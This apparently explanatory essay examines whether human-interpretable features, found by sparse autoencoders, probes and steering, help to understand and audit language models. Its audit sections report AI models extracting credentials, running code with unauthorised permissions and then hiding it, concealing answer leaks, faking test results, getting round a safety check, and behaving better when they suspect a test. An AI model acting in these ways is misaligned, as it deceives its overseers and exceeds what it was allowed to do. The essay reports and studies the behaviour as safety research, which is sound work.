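# Whether human-interpretable features are the right target for understanding neural network behaviour

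## What a human-interpretable feature is and how one is found

Mechanistic interpretability is a field that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying the computation inside it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. Developers choose the procedure and the training data, but they do not write the resulting computation and mostly do not know how it works. The networks that researchers study most are language models, which produce the text in assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals, such as controlling it more precisely.

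A human-interpretable feature is a part of a network's internal activity whose meaning a person can state in words, such as "coffee", "French text" or "deception", and check against examples. Much of this research breaks a network's activity into such features, but researchers disagree about whether looking for them is the right way to understand a network. Some regard them as the natural units of explanation, while others would judge the work by practical results, or by explanations that no person needs to read.

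### Activations and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in many interpretability experiments, the list that passes from layer to layer has 2,304 entries. Inside a layer, the model also computes other lists and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry separately. Researchers usually reserve the word "neuron" for these entries.

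An activation with 2,304 entries is a point in 2,304-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products measures how far the activation extends along the direction. If the total is high whenever the text is about coffee and close to zero otherwise, the direction is a candidate for a coffee feature.

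The best-known evidence for this picture is older than today's language models. In networks that turn words into lists of numbers, the list for "king", minus the list for "man", plus the list for "woman", comes out close to the list for "queen". The linear representation hypothesis generalises from results like this. It holds that an activation is roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on the current input:

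activation ≈ (strength 1 × direction 1) + (strength 2 × direction 2) + …

The strong form of the hypothesis covers every concept a network uses, while the weak form covers only some. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists counterexamples to the strong form and treats the hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings.

There is no agreed definition of "feature". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three. The first is any function of the input, which includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second is a property that humans understand, which excludes whatever a network discovers before people do. For example, AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, might rely on a chemical pattern that no chemist has yet described. Elhage, Hume and colleagues use the third as their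 working definition: a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues instead require a feature to be both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. The choice matters because some of these definitions guarantee that a feature can be named or that it has effects.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

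A neuron in a language model rarely stands for just one thing, so naming the parts of the network takes more than labelling its neurons one by one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another. But the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension, so a network can represent far more features if their directions overlap slightly.

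Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a tiny network that had to store five features, some more important than others, in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network learned to give the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing towards the corners of a pentagon.

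*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a still smaller case to show why rarity helps. Two features, each either present or absent, share a single number, which is the first feature minus the second. A value of 1 means that only the first is present, −1 that only the second is, and 0 that neither is. The scheme fails when both are present, since that also gives 0. If each feature appears independently on 1% of inputs, this happens on one input in 10,000. Reading the features back requires a nonlinear step that separates positive from negative values, usually the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A purely linear readout never accounts for more than half of the variation in either feature, however rare the features are.

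Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie on two neurons and both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, yet the directions are still perpendicular and there are no more features than neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains that polysemanticity can be demonstrated by studying a single neuron, whereas superposition is a property of the whole layer, and showing it conclusively requires finding more features than neurons. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Either way, polysemanticity is a reason to look for directions rather than individual neurons, and there may be many more of these directions than the activation has entries.

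### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for finding such directions without knowing in advance what they mean is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. Written out as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) do in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing SAEs, it has two steps and a loss:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

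x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

x is an activation from the language model. The encoder, the first line, multiplies x by a grid of weights W_E, adds a constant b_E to each result and sets every negative result to zero. This produces h, a much longer list of numbers than x. For Gemma-2-2B, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, used SAEs that turn 2,304 numbers into 16,384. Each entry of h is called a latent. The decoder, the second line, has a fixed direction for each latent. It multiplies the direction of each active latent by that latent's value, then adds the results and a constant b_D. The sum, x̂, is an attempt to rebuild x.

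Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss. Wang and colleagues trained on about half a billion tokens of text. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the real activation and the rebuilt one. On its own, this term would train the SAE to copy its input with any number of latents active. The second term, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the sizes of all the latent values, multiplied by λ, a constant chosen by the researcher. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the copy less accurate.

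Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct than penalizing the sum of their sizes, but the count does not change when a value moves slightly, so it provides no gradient for training. The SAE could lower the sum without making anything sparser by shrinking every latent value and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate. Researchers therefore usually fix each decoder direction at length one. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest latents for each token.

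Researchers have no list of a language model's true features to train an SAE against, so they use reconstruction and sparsity as stand-ins. Neither measures whether a latent is meaningful. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE of unlimited size with exactly one active latent per input, which could rebuild every activation perfectly but offer no insight into any of them. Real SAEs are far from perfect at rebuilding activations. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million latents, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. For reasons like these, many writers use "latent" for a unit of the SAE and "feature" for whatever the network itself represents, so a latent is a candidate for a feature.

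An invented example shows the two terms at work. Imagine a network whose activations have only two entries, and an SAE with three latents, whose directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The network reads the word "espresso" and its activation is (2, 0.05). Set λ at 0.1, and compare two ways of rebuilding that activation:

| | Latent values | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
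| One latent, slightly inexact | 1.95, 0, 0 | 0.005 | 0.195 | 0.200 |
| Two latents, exact | 2.03, 0.06, 0 | 0 | 0.209 | 0.209 |

The inexact version has the lower total loss, because a second latent would add more penalty than it removes in error. The single latent settles at 1.95 rather than 2 because the penalty lowers every value slightly. With λ at 0.01, the exact version would have the lower loss. So the number of latents that activate for "espresso" depends on both the network and the researcher's choice of λ.

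### How a latent gets its label

A trained SAE has thousands or millions of unlabelled latents. People cannot go through them all by hand, so researchers use language models to describe them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran SAEs over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they then showed Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, forty short passages with the active tokens marked, and asked for a brief description of what the passages had in common. One latent was active on phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat" and on the word "regression". The model described these as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often indicating a return or reversal. Labelling a million latents this way would cost about $200.

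The choice of passages affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that showing only the passages where a latent is most active tends to give a crisp description that misses its weaker activity, while sampling passages evenly across all activation strengths can give a description too broad to be useful.

A description of a latent is a guess that needs testing. To test it, researchers usually give a language model the description and a set of new, unmarked passages, and ask it in which passages the latent is active. The share of correct answers is the automated interpretability score. In Karvonen and colleagues' version, as Wang and colleagues describe it, each passage is 21 tokens long, and fifteen passages are used to write the description and fourteen others to test it. Of those fourteen, two come from where the latent is most active, two from a sample weighted towards strong activity,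 and ten from random places in the text. In other versions, the model judges individual tokens or estimates how active the latent is at each token. When it estimates activity, the score is the correlation between its estimates and the real values.

For the first latent of the invented SAE, the fifteen passages mention espresso, roasted beans and a queue outside a café, and the description is "coffee and places that serve it". In the test, the latent is active in four of the fourteen passages. The scoring model picks out three of them and misses one about a pot of tea, where the latent is weakly active. It also wrongly picks a passage about a coffee-coloured sofa, so it gets twelve of the fourteen right and scores 0.86. That score should be compared with 0.71, which a model would get by answering "inactive" every time and being right on ten passages.

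The score measures how well a description fits the inputs that activate a latent, and does not involve the network's output. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) stress in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that labels are based entirely on a latent's activity over samples of text, regardless of its influence on behaviour. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. It takes experiments to determine whether high-scoring latents are also good for changing output, and whether an SAE must learn anything from the network for its latents to score highly.

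### Steering and probes

Steering tests what a direction does to the output. While the network is running, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to its activations, or fixes a latent at a chosen value, and watches how the text changes. For an SAE latent, Wang and colleagues write the change as

new activation = old activation + (α × m) × v

where v is the latent's decoder direction, m is a typical scale for that latent, such as its highest recorded value, and α is the strength that the researcher sets. In the invented network, steering towards coffee would just mean raising the first entry of each activation. Ronge and colleagues recount a real case, in which Anthropic researchers fixed a "transit infrastructure" latent in the model Claude 3 Sonnet at five times its maximum. Asked briefly for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the model had answered "Walk".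 It now answered "Walk across the bridge". Steering does not depend on SAEs, since the direction can come from elsewhere, for instance from the difference between average activations on two sets of texts.

With a probe, the researcher starts by choosing a property, then collects texts with and without it and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart from the activations alone. If the classifier is linear, its weights give a direction for the property. A probe can find only properties that someone thought to label, whereas an SAE may find unexpected ones. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information. As Sharkey and colleagues caution, it does not show that the network uses the information, because a probe can succeed on activity that has no causal connection to the output. A failed linear probe does not show that the information is absent either. In the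 case where two features share one number, a linear probe does badly on both, although a nonlinear probe recovers them almost perfectly.

### Three separate claims

Three claims often appear together in discussions of this work. The existence claim is that networks contain features that people can name. The causal claim is that those features cause the network's behaviour. The research claim is that interpretability should aim to find them.

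To support the existence claim, researchers need descriptions that fit a feature's activity on new text, and some assurance that the directions belong to the network rather than being products of the method. To test the causal claim, they change the feature, leave the rest alone and see whether the output changes as the feature's name suggests it should. Shi and colleagues divide the evidence more finely, into six levels. At the lowest level, something about a feature can be read from the activations. At a higher level, an intervention on the feature changes behaviour through the pathway that the researcher proposed. The highest level is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the computation that the network actually performs. Researchers test this by checking whether the explanation predicts the results of changes that nobody used in building it.

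The research claim is about priorities, so no level on that scale settles it. Someone can accept that a coffee direction exists and steers the model towards coffee, and still think that methods that take fewer resources serve every purpose anyone would want it for. It is also consistent to think that today's SAEs find poor features and that finding better ones is the right goal.

Claims about what a latent represents are confused with claims about its effect on the output, partly because some definitions combine the two. Under the criterion Ronge and colleagues adopt, a part of a model represents a concept only if it is active when the concept appears in the input and manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the output. Calling a latent interpretable in this sense therefore includes a causal claim, but an automated interpretability score supports at most the first condition.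 Researchers also often check a latent's label by steering with it, so the same experiment serves as evidence of the latent's meaning and as a demonstration of control.

Most arguments over the research claim concern prediction and control. Predicting a network means saying in advance what it will output on inputs that weren't used to form the explanation, including inputs unlike any that researchers have tested. Predicting where a latent will be active is much narrower. Controlling a network means intervening to change a chosen aspect of its output without changing the rest. In one *SAEBench* test, for example, the intervention should make a model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken in Paris.

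## The case for seeking features that people can understand

Researchers who look for nameable features usually want to know whether a model is safe to use, and they doubt they can tell from its behaviour alone. Interpretability has been central to Anthropic's research since the company was founded. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the goal an "MRI for AI", meaning a check-up that would probably catch a wide range of problems, from a tendency to lie to weaknesses in a model's safeguards. He expects the field to reach this goal within five to ten years, and says Anthropic aims to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford researcher Christopher Potts defends the field as science and engineering as well as a route to safety.

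### Oversight and discovery

People overseeing a model can learn only so much by watching what it does. If a model tends to deceive people, its answers to questions about its intentions are poor evidence. Amodei compares this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Training that rewards a model for seeming well behaved may also produce only the appearance of good behaviour. If researchers could see representations of deceit or power-seeking inside the model, they would have evidence that does not depend on what the model writes.

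Amodei therefore wants interpretability to serve like a test set, the data that developers keep out of training so that they can measure the result fairly. Developers should be very hesitant to train a model directly on what interpretability tools report, since the model could then learn to make its internals look right as well as its behaviour. They should also avoid consulting the tools too often during one training run, because each change they make in response leaks a little information about the test into the training.

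Features that people can name matter because people decide whether to release a model, and they base that decision on concepts such as deception, disobedience and harm. A measurement unrelated to those concepts would not help them decide. Some laws also require decisions to be explainable. Amodei gives the example of mortgage lending, where this requirement prevents lenders from using opaque models.

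This reasoning shows that the final verdict must be in human terms, but not that every step towards it must be. A probe trained to detect deception also gives a verdict that people understand, and researchers can build the probe without breaking the model's activations into nameable parts.

The argument from discovery is that interpretable features could reveal problems nobody has thought to build a probe for. Amodei's example is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards. Developers now learn of a jailbreak only when somebody finds it by trial and error, but a view of the model's internals might let them block whole classes of jailbreak at once. SAEs can help with this kind of search. Anthropic extracted more than 30 million latents from Claude 3 Sonnet and labelled them automatically, so when the model does something puzzling, an auditor can look up which latents are active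 and read their descriptions.

Coverage is the weak point. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million latents would capture at most about 3% of them. Finding an alarming latent would then be a reason to investigate, but finding none would be little evidence that the model was safe.

### Transfer and scientific payoff

The argument from transfer is that understanding a model's features can help researchers predict its behaviour in situations nobody has tested. Suppose a model answers honestly in 10,000 tests. That score alone is no reason to expect honesty in a situation unlike any of them. But if researchers knew that the honest answers depended on an internal representation of being watched, they could predict that the model would start to lie when it had no sign of an observer. Potts would rely mainly on adversarial behavioural testing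 for now, but would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because behavioural tests will inevitably start to fail as the stakes rise and the scenarios become more adversarial. Potts compares AI without theory to epidemiology without genetics, or structural engineering without models of wind.

Making the prediction about the watched model requires knowing how one representation leads to another, and a list of labelled latents does not show this. Anthropic's work on circuits, which are groups of features that act on one another, comes closer to showing it. When a Claude model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a "Dallas" feature, which activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". Someone who knows these steps can predict what would happen if the "Texas" feature were replaced with one for another state.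 When Amodei wrote his essay, researchers had traced, by hand, only a small number of the millions of circuits he expects to exist.

The remaining argument is that basic science proves useful in ways nobody can specify beforehand. Potts points to theoretical physics before the atomic bomb, number theory before modern encryption and information theory before digital communication. All these fields succeeded, so the list cannot show how often obscure research becomes useful. Potts's examples from AI are stronger evidence. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see what an image classifier was responding to, and used it to build one that outperformed competing classifiers. Later, the discovery of induction heads, components of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in the text, led to better designs for a different family of networks.

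These successes are evidence for studying how networks work, but much weaker evidence for studying them through concepts that people can name. The improvements that Potts says interpretability should aim for involve "no human priors", only usable accounts of where models succeed and fail.

Potts also acknowledged in August 2025 that interpretability research still had no success story in safety. That year, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered its users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced its causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody caught the problem early or helped fix it by studying the model's internals.

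### The hidden-goal audit

One way to test whether interpretability helps auditors is to plant a flaw in a model and see who finds it. Amodei outlines such an experiment, which Marks and colleagues carried out in 2025. A red team trained a flaw into a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its tasks, and several blue teams tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, and some of the teams used interpretability tools productively.

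The design has an advantage over audits of ordinary models, because the organisers know the right answer and can tell whether a team has found it. But a team that succeeds with a tool might have succeeded without it. Measuring the tool's contribution would require comparing teams that had the same model, training data and time, and differed only in whether they could use the tool. Amodei's outline contains no such comparison. The blue teams also knew that there was something to find, which an auditor of a new model does not. So the experiment shows that interpretability can be part of a successful search for a hidden flaw, but not how much it contributes to that success.

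### Latents in the Claude Mythos Preview audit

An audit of a model with no planted flaw provides a fuller record. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. Earlier versions of the model, while in use by Anthropic's staff, had searched for passwords they were not supposed to have and, in a few rare cases, taken steps that hid what they had done. Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used its latents to pick out suspicious episodes during training and to examine incidents the company already knew about.

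To pick out episodes, Anthropic began with a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend). An automated procedure compared texts with and without each concept to find the matching latents. Anthropic then sampled training transcripts at intervals, recorded each latent's highest value in each one, and flagged transcripts where that value was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups where the latent was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story about it. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

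For each latent, a threshold like this flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts even if nothing is wrong, so the result depends heavily on the sorting that follows. Anthropic never used the latents directly as a training signal, in keeping with Amodei's rule about test sets. But it sometimes changed the training to fix problems found through the latents, which is the slower kind of leak Amodei warns about.

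In one flagged episode, a latent labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the computer's files for its scoring criteria, which it eventually found. In another, the model had to delete files as part of a code change, but a setup mistake had left it without a deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, and a latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it considered doing so. The solution was valid, so a check of the result would have passed it. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding a step the model represents as wrong could teach it to disregard restrictions elsewhere.

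The emptied files are the card's best example for the argument from discovery. Anyone reading that transcript could see what the model did, but there was little reason to pick it out of a very large number of transcripts. But the search started from a list of concepts that people had drawn up, and they added some others they noticed along the way. Probes for the same concepts might have flagged the same episode.

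Anthropic also wanted to know what lay behind the incidents it had already found. In one, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it lacked the credentials, and the user replied that it had managed before. The model then searched through files and tried to extract credentials from the memory of another running program. A latent for security risks and data leaks became active at the first inspection and more active during the memory scan. A latent for unsafe or risky code peaked when the model proposed the most intrusive tools, and one for persisting after failure was active after each error. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model represented its actions as risky, but found no clear evidence that it represented them as wrong.

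Two incidents involved a cover-up, and the latents added different information in each. In the first, the model found a way to run code with permissions it was not meant to have, and designed the code to remove itself afterwards. A comment in the code gave a plausible reason for the removal, which was to keep later file comparisons tidy. But latents for strategic manipulation were active as the model ran the clean-up commands, and a latent for concealed or deceptive actions was active on the line that triggered the exploit. This was evidence against the innocent explanation in the comment.

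In the second case, the model had instructions not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer and submitted it. It also widened the margin of error around the answer, reasoning in plain text that this should look "tight but not implausibly tight". An auditor would have caught this from the text alone, but the latents added evidence about the search itself. No worrying latent was active while the model wrote the search, which suggests that it saw the answer by accident, although an SAE that has missed many concepts cannot rule out intent.

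Anthropic concludes from such cases that the earlier versions were aware that their actions were deceptive. Another incident shows why this is hard to establish from latents. After an automated safety check stopped the model from putting a dangerous setting into a script, the model wrote a version that left the user to add the setting later. Latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active as it did so. But a second tool, which turns activations into short descriptions in plain English, produced text that presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the latents as tracking that the model was getting round a check, not as indicating that it considered this wrong. Similarly, the concealment latents in the cover-ups may be active whenever the model writes code that hides something, whatever its reason.

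### What steering revealed

Anthropic also tested whether some of these latents affected what the model did. In the credential search example, it steered with the "unsafe and risky code" latent, adding or subtracting its direction while the model continued from the same transcript. From the label, one would expect adding the direction to make the search more likely and subtracting it to make it less likely.

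Subtracting the latent reduced the search, and the model tried to complete the task by ordinary means. Adding a moderate amount of it also reduced the search, because the model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate steering towards such a latent made the bad action more common, while stronger steering made it less common.

Anthropic suggests that these latents carry both the idea of a forbidden action and disapproval of it. In this account, a little steering makes the idea more prominent, while more steering triggers a refusal. To support this, Anthropic compared the "unsafe and risky code" direction with its collection of directions for emotions. The ten most similar emotions were all unpleasant and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". The similarity was slight, at 0.13 on a scale where 1 means the same direction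 and 0 means perpendicular. The steering experiment shows that the latent influences behaviour in the area its label describes, but an auditor who knew only the label would have predicted the wrong effect from adding it.

In a second experiment, Anthropic studied destructive actions, such as deleting files that the user had not asked to delete. It cut real transcripts off just before the destructive step and had the model continue from there many times, while steering it with SAE latents, emotion directions or personality trait directions. It obtained the emotion directions by comparing the model's activations on stories whose characters felt different emotions.

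Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect. Without steering, activity along the pleasant emotion directions also tended to be stronger before destructive actions than in similar transcripts where the model stopped to think, and activity along the unpleasant ones tended to be weaker.

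A calmer state makes a model more reckless, a result Anthropic calls somewhat unexpected. This is good evidence that concepts with human names can reveal causes that behavioural tests would not suggest. It is weaker evidence for SAEs, because the three groups of directions with reliable effects all came from the emotion and personality sets, whose concepts researchers had chosen before looking for them in the activations.

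### Whether the knowledge carried over

The history of Mythos Preview supports part of the argument from transfer. When Anthropic first let its staff use the model, it did not know how much risk the early versions posed. It had seen milder reward hacking during training but could not tell how this would carry over to real use. Its automated behavioural tests did not imitate long sessions on networked computers well, and the serious incidents happened in those sessions. Potts expects behavioural testing to fail in this kind of way.

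The latents helped to explain the incidents after people knew about them, but there is no sign that they helped anyone to foresee them. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the system card, specialists in alignment, interpretability and security spent 24 hours assessing the model before its internal release. They found no coherent misaligned goals and missed the most concerning behaviour, which came to light only when Anthropic monitored the model in use. A day is a short time for an audit, so this is weak evidence about what a longer one might have found.

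Anthropic also tried to work out how training had produced the bad behaviour, but the latents were little help. It had versions of the model from before and after post-training (the later stages that turn a predictor of text into an assistant) continue transcripts cut off just before a bad action. After post-training, cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour were more common, while concealment and destructive actions were slightly less common. Anthropic could not tie these changes to particular latents. The effect of steering with a given latent often changed over the course of post-training, and a latent's effect on behaviour had no clear relation to how much its activity had risen or fallen.

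Anthropic had some success with a simpler method: searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the behaviour. In some cases this turned up examples that had rewarded something very similar. The instability of the latents is the more serious result for the argument from transfer. If a latent's effect changes between two stages of one model's training, auditors cannot assume that what they learned about it will hold for the finished model, let alone the next one.

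### Probes and text descriptions in later audits

Over the rest of 2026, Anthropic kept interpreting its models' internals in human terms but relied less on SAEs. In June, it published the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. For this model, Anthropic trained probes for a list of concerns and ran them on every transcript during most of post-training. It then gave the suspicious transcripts to a Claude-based investigator whose main tool was a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text.

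The one surprise came from a probe for boredom, which flagged a coding task in which the model had found the reference solution in the project's history, copied from it, and presented the work to the user without mentioning this. Nobody had designed the probe to catch cheating. Its success suggests that people can discover some things even with concepts they choose in advance, provided that they choose many and apply them widely.

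Anthropic wanted to detect when a model represents that its work will be graded, but SAEs failed at this task. In the Mythos Preview audit, the text descriptions had indicated such "grader awareness" on about 10% of the tokens in an episode where the model deleted a test file and did not report it. The SAE had latents for knowingly breaking rules, but Anthropic found none for graders. It tried again with Mythos 5 and still found none. Either the SAEs had not learned such a latent, or the procedure for interpreting latents did not identify it. Anthropic thinks both are likely when a concept is complex and built from several others. Deceiving an overseer is such a concept, so the gap affects the cases where Amodei most wants interpretability.

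Anthropic compared its internal methods for detecting grader awareness with a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning. The monitor looked for mentions of guidelines or instructions that were not in the task, and flagged far fewer episodes than the text descriptions did. The descriptions can be wrong, so more flags do not prove better detection, but probes built from pairs of contrasting prompts largely agreed with them. Both the descriptions and the probes showed grader awareness rising during training in the environments where Anthropic thought it most likely to cause trouble. Someone with only the written reasoning would have seen this trend but badly underestimated its extent.

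The awareness also affected what the model wrote. When Anthropic steered against it, the model's training score fell, and the model less often drew attention to its own good conduct, declared that it was following instructions or flagged minor choices as judgment calls. These habits are superficial, and Anthropic saw no serious rise in misbehaviour.

Safety tests raise a similar problem, because a model may behave better if it suspects a test. In the Mythos Preview audit, Anthropic found signs of such suspicion in 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated test scenarios, compared with about 0.3% in ordinary internal use. In most of the test cases, the model did not mention its suspicion. When Anthropic steered against the suspicion, as it had done with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved moderately more often, mainly by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it. The behavioural scores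 had made the model look slightly safer than it was, and reading its output alone would not have revealed this. This strongly supports the argument from oversight because it exposes a fault in the behavioural tests themselves. The evidence came from text descriptions and from directions for concepts that researchers had named in advance, not from SAE latents.

The analysis of internals in Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 no longer used SAEs. A Claude-based investigator used a natural language autoencoder to examine transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, most of them from an early version of the model. The November card for the 5.2 models again has a section on model internals, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

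In one of the September examples, a coding conversation, the model reported that one of its two strategies for a computer game "wins decisively" in its own trial runs. It had no means of running code, so a careful reader could have worked out that the trials never took place. The descriptions of its activations referred to the report as invented, which is some evidence that the model was not simply mistaken.

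The other example is a simulated conversation, spread over many months, with a user who had become heavily dependent on the model. The model behaved well: it declined to make major decisions for the user and suggested talking to friends and a therapist. Neither the user nor the model mentioned graders, but the descriptions repeatedly presented the conversation as an exercise that someone would score. Only much later did the model's written reasoning briefly mention the possibility that the whole scenario was a role-play or a test. Until then, an auditor with only the text would have had no reason to ask whether the model's good behaviour depended on the belief that someone was grading it.

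## The case for judging interpretability by practical results

In Anthropic's audits, SAEs supplied less of the useful evidence than directions for concepts chosen in advance, despite years of work on SAEs. Some researchers conclude that the field has been judging its methods by the wrong standard, and they would rank a method by what it lets people do, such as detecting when a model lies or repairing a safety test that has stopped working. In their view, parts that people can name matter only if the names help with such tasks.

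Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind holds a version of this view. It used to aim for complete reverse-engineering, an account of everything a network computes. In December 2025 it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up this aim. The team was disappointed by the progress made, and most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that now matters, that of large models working through long chains of reasoning in complicated settings. Meanwhile, models had begun to do things worth investigating, such as recognising tests and exploiting loopholes. The team's main concern is the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and puts extra value on work that would help if AGI came in two to five.

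### From a distant goal to a test

The models that worry the team most do not exist yet, so it cannot measure its progress on them directly. It therefore starts from a goal for future models, which it calls a North Star, and looks for a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks that goal. These are some of its own pairings:

| Goal for future models | Proxy task today |
|---|---|
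| Stop models acting differently when someone tests them | Find a model that behaves well because it suspects a test, and suppress the suspicion |
| Identify hidden goals | Train a known goal into a model and ask researchers who don't know it to find it |
| Detect deception | Catch models lying in ordinary use, for instance about having faked a test |
| Control what a model learns from flawed data | Train on data where every example contains a misleading cue, and stop the model learning the cue without changing the data |

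A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would convince the researchers that they had made progress on the goal.

The team then tries the simplest methods that might work. These include rewording the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering, training a probe, and the prefill attack, in which the researcher writes the opening words of the model's answer (say, "My secret plan is") and lets the model continue. The researchers develop a more elaborate method only if these fail, after working out what went wrong, and they compare it with the simple methods on the same task. The team calls this approach minimalism. They don't object to a complex method that performs better, but added complexity brings more settings to tune and more places for bugs, and running the method on the largest models may be impractical.

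Researchers may also start from curiosity, as long as they look for a test afterwards. The team aims to check after two weeks whether an exploration is leading anywhere. In one project it supervised, two researchers compared a model trained to reason at length with its base model. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at detecting when to do so. So they let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

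That test concerned what a model could do, which the team insists on. It considers "this latent matters causally, and its examples suggest that it represents test awareness" worse evidence than "steering with this vector makes the model commit blackmail more often". The first depends on how the researcher interprets a latent, while anyone can check the second by counting how often the model commits blackmail.

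### What reconstruction scores failed to show

The team adopted this procedure after spending much of 2024 on SAEs, which it hoped could turn any activation into something interpretable. It compared SAE designs by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. The designs improved, but in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk that accompanied the announcement, Nanda (2025) said that he had learned little in the first half of 2024.

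Nobody knew how to tell from an SAE's reconstruction score what the SAE was good for. Perfect reconstruction would have meant a great deal, but it was never realistic. Suppose one SAE fails to account for 20% of the variation in a model's activations and its successor fails to account for 15%. The successor reconstructs the activations more accurately, but an auditor looking for deception needs to know whether the signs of deception are in the part that both SAEs miss, and the percentages do not show this.

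The team got clearer answers from tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built on a few SAE latents would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. They were better for finding things nobody was looking for. Two researchers studying why models produce made-up facts came across some latents that were active on names the model had information about, and others that were active on names it had no information about. Steering with these latents could make the model produce a made-up answer where it would otherwise have responded that it didn't know, or respond that it didn't know the answer to an easy question.

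The team concluded that SAEs are a strong tool for researchers who do not yet know what they are looking for. It recommends that researchers who already have a concept in mind collect examples of it and build a probe or steering vector from them. It cut back its own SAE research as a result. The advice against using SAEs for known concepts is based on direct comparisons, in which SAEs did worse. The claim that SAEs are good for open-ended search relies on a few striking finds, with no count of how often such a search turns up nothing or how often a search that takes less work would have found the same thing.

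### A safety test that stopped working

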